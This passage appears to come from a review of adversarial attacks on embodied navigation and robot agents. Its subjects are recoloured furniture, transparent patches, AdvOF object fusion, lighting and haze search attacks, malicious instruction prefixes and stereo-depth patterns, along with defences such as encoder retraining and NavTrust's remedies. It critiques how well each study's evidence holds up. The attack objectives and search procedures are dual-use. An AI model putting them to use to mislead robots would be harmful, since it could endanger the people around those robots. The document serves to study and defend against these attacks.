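
These experiments tested only HAMT, a model from 2021, in buildings from its training data. Every altered object filled at least 40% of one of the 36 views in the panorama, which excludes most things a visitor could leave behind unnoticed. The simulator also moved the agent along the correct route until it reached the object, as in the yoga-ball tests.

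The rendered images were also cruder than photographs. Even without an attack, this lowered HAMT's success rate from 75.61% to 69.64% across R2R's validation episodes in familiar buildings. Yang and colleagues used the same renderer for attacked and normal buildings, so the cruder images don't explain the differences in the table. They did not test random colours of the same strength. Random colours would be very unlikely to make an agent stop in 76% of cases, but they could account for part of the fall from 82% to 54% in completed instructions.

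This study did not test a real painted sofa. Printing and room lighting both change colours, and later researchers used lighting itself as an attack. Work on robot arms suggests that these obstacles can be overcome. *Tex3D* (2026) reports task failure rates of up to 96.7% in experiments that put optimised textures on the objects the arm handles, in simulation and with a real robot. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), patches computed without access to the target model made a real robot fail in all three demonstrations, each with the patch in a different position. These results may not carry over to navigation, because a robot arm usually works at close range and often has a fixed camera, while a navigation agent sees an object from across the room and then from beside it.

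### Hiding the object the user wants

*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2024) uses a change that is easier to make, a partly transparent patch that an attacker could stick on an object. The agent is given a type of object, such as "bed", and has to find one. It relies on Mask R-CNN, a model that detects and outlines objects in an image. If the patch stops Mask R-CNN from detecting the target, the agent may go past it. The attacker needs the detector's weights but not those of the navigation system.

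The researchers place virtual cameras in circles around the object and keep the positions from which the detector recognises it confidently. They then use a differentiable renderer to work out how to change the patch to increase the detector's error across these views. They optimise the patch's colours before its transparency, because changing both at once can make the patch easy for people to notice.

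For a television, the detector missed 19% of the views without a patch, 30% with a patch of random colours and 98.35% with the finished patch. Chen and colleagues say they tested on 100 views not used for optimisation, but 98.35% cannot be a share of 100 views. All the figures fit 121 views, which is close to the total including the 20 used for optimisation, so some of the test views may not have been new.

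The effect on navigation was smaller. Average success fell from 94.85% to 72.46%, and SPL fell from 51.87% to 30.99%. The agent still found the television 60% of the time, presumably because it sees the object many times and needs to recognise it only once or twice. Success at finding a bed didn't change, though the agent took longer routes. For plants, an earlier method that recolours the whole object cut success to 37.5%, compared with 62.5% for the patch.

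Judging by the success rates, each object was tested in only about 12 to 25 episodes. For example, the rate for plants without an attack matches 15 successes in 16. With so few episodes, the ranking of the two methods for any one object could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues suggest printing the patch on transparent film with a laser printer, but they did no physical experiments. They ran the navigation tests in Habitat, which can't display transparent materials. The patch was therefore more visible there than in the renderer used to design it, so the tests don't show that a discreet patch works.

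### A chair that registers as a table

Many newer agents use general vision-language models in place of a network built for navigation. *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) attacks four of them: VLMaps, CoW, CLIP-Fields and ORION. These agents build a map in which each location stores an embedding of what the camera saw there. To find "the chair", the agent computes the embedding of the word and heads for the location whose embedding matches best. The attack exploits the same kind of matching as Islam and colleagues' attack on LM-Nav's stored photos, but it changes an object instead of a file.

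The attack, AdvOF, finds the object in images from several positions, combines them into a 3D cloud of coloured points, and looks for small changes to the points that minimise

L₃D + average over views of wᵥ × L₂D(v)

The first term, L₃D, keeps the object's colour and shape close to the original. The second term moves the object's embedding in each view v towards the attacker's chosen label, such as "table", and keeps the background's embedding the same. The weight wᵥ is larger for views that show the object clearly and at close range. AdvOF processes the views one at a time and rejects a change that would undo its progress on the previous view.

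In one example, the model's label changed from "chair" (0.44 confidence) to "table" (0.81). An earlier method, adding noise to the whole image, only lowered the confidence in "chair" to 0.41. Computing a separate patch for each view lowered it to 0.13, but these patches didn't work from new angles.

AdvOF lost at most 25.0% of its effect when Xie and colleagues swapped the image encoder for another version of the same model. It lost much more against an agent with a different vision-language model. An attacker who doesn't know which model the robot uses would therefore have a much weaker attack.

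When an instruction lists several places to visit, altering an object at the first place does more damage than altering one at the last, because the agent goes to the wrong area and then misses the later places too.

An attacker could in principle steer an agent by making it label a chair as a table, because a user who asks for the table would then send the robot to the chair. Xie and colleagues measured whether the agent reached the correct object and whether its perception was wrong, but not how often it arrived at the decoy. They propose painting or 3D printing the altered object, but tested it only in simulation. They inserted the changes into the recorded colour and depth images and rebuilt the map, so they didn't test an object that a printer could produce.

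The attack also worked when the images were sheared, shrunk, brightened, darkened or made noisy. This is unsurprising, because the object was designed to work from many distances and angles.

### Training the encoder to ignore patches

Changing the model itself is a more promising defence. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm using a camera image and a written instruction. The paper's attack places a patch in the camera's view to change the embeddings of the image as much as possible. The attacker needs only the weights of the encoders, which turn images and words into embeddings, not those of the large model that chooses the actions.

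The defence retrains the image encoder, E, against patches that the attack keeps producing during training. It minimises

½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v with patch) − E₀(v)‖²

where v is an ordinary image and E₀ is the original encoder. The first term preserves the encoder's behaviour on ordinary images. The second teaches it to produce the same embedding with the patch as without it. The rest of OpenVLA needs no retraining, because it receives the same kind of embeddings as before.

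Averaged over four sets of simulated tasks, OpenVLA failed this often:

| Patch in view | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random colours | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Xu and colleagues' own patch | 100% | 65.8% |
| Earlier patch, aimed at the arm's direction | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| Earlier patch, aimed at the size of action errors | 97.4% | 78.3% |

Retraining almost eliminated the harm from random patches and barely reduced normal performance, but it removed only about half of the additional failures that the researchers' own patch caused. It helped least on the longest tasks, where the retrained model still failed 91.2% of the time with that patch in view. Navigation also depends on a chain of correct choices, so retraining may be a weak defense there too.

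Xu and colleagues report no test with an adaptive attacker, who would compute a new patch against the retrained encoder. Such an attacker could well do better than 65.8%, since the new encoder has usable gradients, as the old one did.

The defence would also need different training to protect an agent like HAMT. Xu and colleagues' patch covers about 5% of the image and isn't part of the scene, so the encoder can learn to ignore it. A recoloured sofa may fill 40% of a view, and the instruction may tell the agent to turn left at it, so the encoder would have to recognise the sofa and ignore only its altered colours. Developers could train for this by rendering the same furniture in many adversarial colours, from many angles, and matching each embedding to that of the original, but none of the navigation studies above tried it.

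## Attacks without model access, and tests of defences (2025 to 2026)

Recolouring a sofa to mislead HAMT requires the model's weights, which a company selling robots may keep secret. Two later attacks work without the weights, one by changing the lighting in a home and the other by adding haze to the camera images. In both, the attacker runs the agent, measures how badly it does, changes the lighting or haze a little, and runs it again.

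### Searching for the worst lighting

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, attacked two agents, SPOC and FLaRe, in simulated homes. Unlike in R2R, the agent has to find an object, fetch one or visit every room without being given a description of the route. The attack, ILA, controls a single light for the whole home.

It first looks for the worst steady brightness. In each round the attacker runs the whole episode twice, once slightly brighter and once slightly darker than before, and usually moves towards whichever setting gives the higher score

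J = Σ (t / T) × dₜ

where dₜ is the agent's distance from the goal at step t and T is the number of steps. In an episode of 100 steps, being 4 metres from the goal adds 0.4 to the score at step 10 and 3.6 at step 90. Late errors count for more because the agent can often correct early ones. The search ends as soon as an episode fails.

The attacker then switches the light on and off during the episode. At each step, the attacker works out what the agent would do next with the light on and with it off, and compares the resulting headings with the direction of the goal. If the agent would face 10 degrees away from the goal in the current light but 40 degrees away after a change, the attacker switches the light. Looking only one step ahead avoids running the episode to the end for every possible switch.

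ASR here is the share of normally successful episodes that fail under attack.

| Agent and task | Random brightness | Worst steady brightness | With switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, finding an object | 23.23% | 60.38% | 96.23% |
| SPOC, fetching | 75.00% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, visiting rooms | 23.75% | 52.44% | 70.73% |
| FLaRe, finding an object | 12.20% | 47.27% | 52.73% |
| FLaRe, fetching | 17.27% | 68.81% | 93.58% |
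| FLaRe, visiting rooms | 15.08% | 57.48% | 74.80% |

The full attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 52.73% to 100%, compared with 12.20% to 75.00% for random brightness. But Li and colleagues present ILA as a test of everyday lighting, and the highest figures come from unlimited switching, which anyone at home would notice. When they allowed only three switches per episode, ASR for SPOC's object search was 65.09%, not much more than with a steady light. Timing mattered less than the number of switches in this task, since switching at random moments, as many times as in the full attack, gave 85.85%. Timing mattered more in FLaRe's fetching task, where ASR was 74.31% with random moments and 93.58% with chosen ones.

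### Failures by chance

SPOC and FLaRe sample their actions at random, so an agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next under identical conditions. A search that stops at the first failure will count these chance failures as successes for the attack. If an agent has a 5% chance of failing each run, it will fail at least once in 20 runs with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the lighting has no effect. The random-brightness test gave the agent only one chance to fail, so it was less likely to record a chance failure.

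Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs in normal light, but their ASRs suggest that the agents' results varied between runs. For SPOC's object search, the ASRs correspond to 23 of 99 episodes that succeeded in normal light for random brightness, 56 of 102 for a search over wall textures, and 64 of 106 for the steady light. All three tests used the same 200 episodes, so the number of successes in normal light apparently changed from one experiment to the next.

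Brightness probably has some effect of its own. In a preliminary test, SPOC's success rate varied by almost ten percentage points across 21 brightness levels, whereas the difference between 99 and 106 successes out of 200 is only 3.5 points. The jump from three switches to unlimited switching is also too large to attribute to chance. The steady-light figures are harder to trust. The search over wall textures also gave the agent repeated chances to fail, and its ASR of 54.90% is close to the 60.38% for lighting. A fair control would rerun each episode in normal light as many times as the search ran it.

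SPOC's fetching results may also come from very few episodes. The ASRs of 75.00% for random brightness and 87.50% for wall textures are consistent with as few as eight episodes in which SPOC succeeded without an attack.

### Haze on every frame

Like earlier work, *AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) uses R2R and attacks HAMT. It also attacks MapGPT, which has no navigation training and prompts a general vision-language model, here Qwen3-VL or GPT-4V, to choose each move.

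AdvNav adds the same noise to every frame of an episode. The noise is smooth, with broad lighter and darker areas, and looks like haze or dust on the lens. A few numbers determine the whole pattern, so the attacker can search for a good one without gradients. In each round, the attacker

1. adds each of ten candidate patterns to the current noise,
2. runs the whole instruction with each of the ten results,
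3. keeps the most harmful one as the new noise, or, if none is an improvement, keeps the old noise and subtracts patterns in the next round instead of adding them,
4. combines and randomly alters the two best patterns to produce the next ten candidates.

The search lasts up to 20 rounds, or 200 runs of one instruction, and took 6.77 rounds on average.

If the agent leaves the correct route, the attacker judges the noise by navigation error and SPL. Most small changes to the noise leave the route as it was, though, and then these measures say nothing about which candidate is better. For those cases AdvNav has an action score:

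R = Σ (probability of the likeliest wrong option − probability of the correct option)

Suppose a route has two choices. Without noise, the agent gives the correct option a probability of 0.70 and the best wrong one 0.20 at the first choice, then 0.60 and 0.30 at the second. The score is −0.50 − 0.30 = −0.80. With haze added, the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.30, then 0.47 and 0.44, so the score is −0.30 − 0.03 = −0.33. The agent still takes the correct route, but it comes close to a wrong turn at the second choice, so the attacker keeps this haze and builds on it.

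Li and Jiang gave three simpler attacks the same query budget. ASR again counts only instructions that the agent completes without an attack.

| Attack | HAMT | MapGPT, Qwen3-VL | MapGPT, GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in brightness | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Black patch | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
| AdvNav | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

AdvNav's lead on HAMT is well supported. The building-by-building results add up to 739 failures in 1,487 normally successful episodes, compared with 576 for the black patch. The MapGPT samples are much smaller. With Qwen3-VL, the figures correspond to 62 failures in 94 episodes for AdvNav and 57 in 97 for Gaussian noise, a gap that could easily be chance. The same goes for GPT-4V, where AdvNav's figure fits 55 failures in 63 episodes. The totals also differ between attacks, so Li and Jiang apparently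 didn't score all of them on the same episodes.

They report no repeated normal runs either, but the weakest attack in each column had the same number of attempts, so its result sets a rough limit on how many failures chance could explain. That limit is about 8% for HAMT, 18% for MapGPT with Qwen3-VL, and 27% for MapGPT with GPT-4V, so most of the failures under AdvNav seem to come from the noise.

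### How much a black-box attacker still needs

Both studies describe their attacks as black-box, and neither uses weights or gradients. But AdvNav still requires an attacker who can restart the same instruction from the same place up to 200 times, edit the camera feed, and see the distance to the goal, the correct route and the probability of every option. A robot in someone's home makes the journey only once and does not expose these probabilities.

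On a sample of instructions for HAMT, Li and Jiang measured an attack success rate of 47.87% for the full method, 30.85% without the action score, and 23.40% for random search. An attacker who can see only where the robot goes, and not the probabilities, would therefore do little better than someone trying patterns at random.

ILA needs less access during the attack, because the attacker only has to reach a light switch. But to choose when to flip it, the attacker must know what the agent would do at that moment with the light on and with it off, which requires a copy of the agent and an accurate simulation of the home. Neither team tested on a physical robot.

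An attack that doesn't need the model's weights is not always easier to carry out. Yang and colleagues' white-box attack on HAMT works without knowing the instruction, while AdvNav searches for new noise for each instruction. Someone who controls the camera feed could also black it out, so haze is mainly useful to an attacker who wants the failure to look like a dirty lens. AdvNav is better suited to developers, who have all the access it requires, and Li and Jiang also offer it as a tool for stress tests.

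### Ordinary faults and four remedies

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader range of faults, most of which need no attacker, on three agents that follow instructions and four that search for objects. Eight of the faults affect the colour image, including motion blur, poor light, lens flare, a black spot in the centre and missing frames. Four affect the depth sensor, which measures distance. The instruction tests hide words, capitalise them or rewrite the sentence in another tone.

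Two tests use malicious prompts, one by putting a misleading phrase before the instruction and the other by inserting it into the system prompt, the standing text that tells the model how to behave. NavTrust labels the second kind white-box, although inserting text doesn't require gradients. The misleading prefixes lowered success by roughly 10 to 30%, which is no more than the 22 to 40% drop from rewriting the instruction in a professional or formal tone. A phrase optimised against the model, like the suffixes that misled VELMA, would be a harder test.

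NavTrust's main measure is the share of normal performance that an agent keeps under each fault, averaged over the faults. For example, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time normally, 45% under one fault and 30% under another scores (0.75 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.625.

Jiang and colleagues tried four remedies. Three of them change the model, and they tested these on an agent called ETPNav:

- Data augmentation adds faulty images and depth readings to the training data.
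- In distillation, a model that has already had such training teaches a second one to make the same choices from faulty input.
- Adapters are small extra layers that learn to correct the input while the rest of the network stays fixed.

ETPNav normally succeeds in 65% of R2R episodes. With faulty depth readings and no remedy, it kept 0.62 of that.

| Remedy | Kept with image faults | Kept with depth faults | SR under the worst depth fault |
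|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new fault each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 | 31% |
| Augmentation, one fault per episode | 0.92 | 0.72 | 25% |
| The same, with stronger faults | 0.94 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 | 54% |

Distillation is the best choice overall. Adapters did best on depth but failed badly on images. Jiang and colleagues attribute that failure to a poor fit between the adapters and the image encoder.

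The fourth remedy is a language model that rewrites each instruction in a standard style and removes unsafe text before the agent receives it. A fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 raised the share of performance kept under instruction faults by 0.14 to 0.32, depending on the agent. OpenAI's o3, prompted but not fine-tuned, raised it by 0.03 to 0.20. LLaMA was better at removing malicious text, and o3 was better at rephrasing instructions written in unusual styles.

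They also ran two of the agents on a wheeled robot in a laboratory. ETPNav and Uni-NaVid, which uses only colour images, both reached the goal in 25 steps under normal conditions. In poor light with sensor noise, Uni-NaVid failed and ETPNav took 50 steps, or 42 after augmentation. When frames went missing, Uni-NaVid failed again and ETPNav took 52 steps, or 46 after augmentation. With a professionally worded instruction, ETPNav failed and Uni-NaVid took 55 steps. After the language model rewrote the instruction, ETPNav took 49 steps and Uni-NaVid took 33. These results agree with the simulation, but each is a single step count on one route, and a difference between 50 and 42 steps could be due to chance.

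The problem also affects models that were not built for navigation. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the robot-testing company Robocurve found that current general-purpose models controlling a robot attempted dangerous tasks far more often when the camera images were blurred or doctored.

### Why random faults are a weak test of security

Suppose a model computes the score of an option by adding up the values in an image, each multiplied by a weight of +w or −w. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If random noise raises or lowers each value by ε, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about εw × √150,528, or 388εw. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can make every change move the score in the same direction, for a total of 150,528εw. This is 388 times the typical effect of random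 noise, although each value changes by the same amount.

Neural networks are more complicated than this, but the same gap appears in experiments. For instance, Xu and colleagues' retrained image encoder was far more robust to random patches than to optimised ones.

An attacker can also choose which fault to cause, so the average over faults is a poor measure of security. After the strongest augmentation, ETPNav kept 0.75 of its performance averaged across the depth faults, but its success rate fell to 29% when depth readings were missing. Glass and mirrors cause missing readings, so an attacker might produce this fault with a few reflective panels. The augmentation also trained the agent on the same types of fault used in the test, whereas an attacker could use other types.

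Jiang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. The lighting and haze studies tested no defences, and the noise-based detector for altered map photos has not been tested against an adaptive attacker either. Lin and colleagues trained a navigator against an attacker that kept learning, but that attacker only swapped words. Running AdvNav's search against the retrained ETPNav would directly test NavTrust's remedies.

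### Depth as a backup for the camera

In NavTrust, agents that use depth were less affected by poor colour images. Missing frames lowered success by 15 percentage points for ETPNav and not at all for L3MVN, both of which have depth sensors. The three agents that rely on colour images lost 22 to 27 points. Adding a depth sensor might therefore help protect against attacks on the camera.

This protection depends on accurate depth readings. Random noise in the depth readings cut L3MVN's success rate from 50% to 2%. It cut VLFM's from 50% to 0%, although VLFM had been the most robust to image faults. WMNav bases most of its decisions on the colour image, and its success rate fell only from 55% to 49%.

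Many robots also compute depth from two ordinary cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures its shift between them, which is inversely proportional to its distance. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns cause errors in this method. If stripes repeat every 10 pixels and the true shift is 20 pixels, shifts of 10 and 30 match equally well. An object 6 metres away could then appear to be 12 or 4 metres away.

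The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test of this weakness on a real vehicle. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the vehicle's perception system estimated that part of the car was closer than it was, enough to trigger braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small pattern in the right place could be enough. The pattern's design seems to matter, though. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away and was estimated to be at 7.1 metres.

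Rampazzi's team did not test navigation agents that follow instructions, but an agent that plans its route from stereo depth would have the same problem. The attacker needs no access to the robot and no knowledge of its instruction, and a striped fence can have the same effect by accident. Sensors that time reflected light avoid this weakness because they don't match two images, but NavTrust tests other faults specific to them.

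To defend against the attack, the University of Florida team changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repetition and avoid choosing a wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to repetitive patterns. Because these changes address the cause of the error, they may handle unfamiliar patterns better than training on a fixed list of faults. The announcement includes no figures on how well they work.
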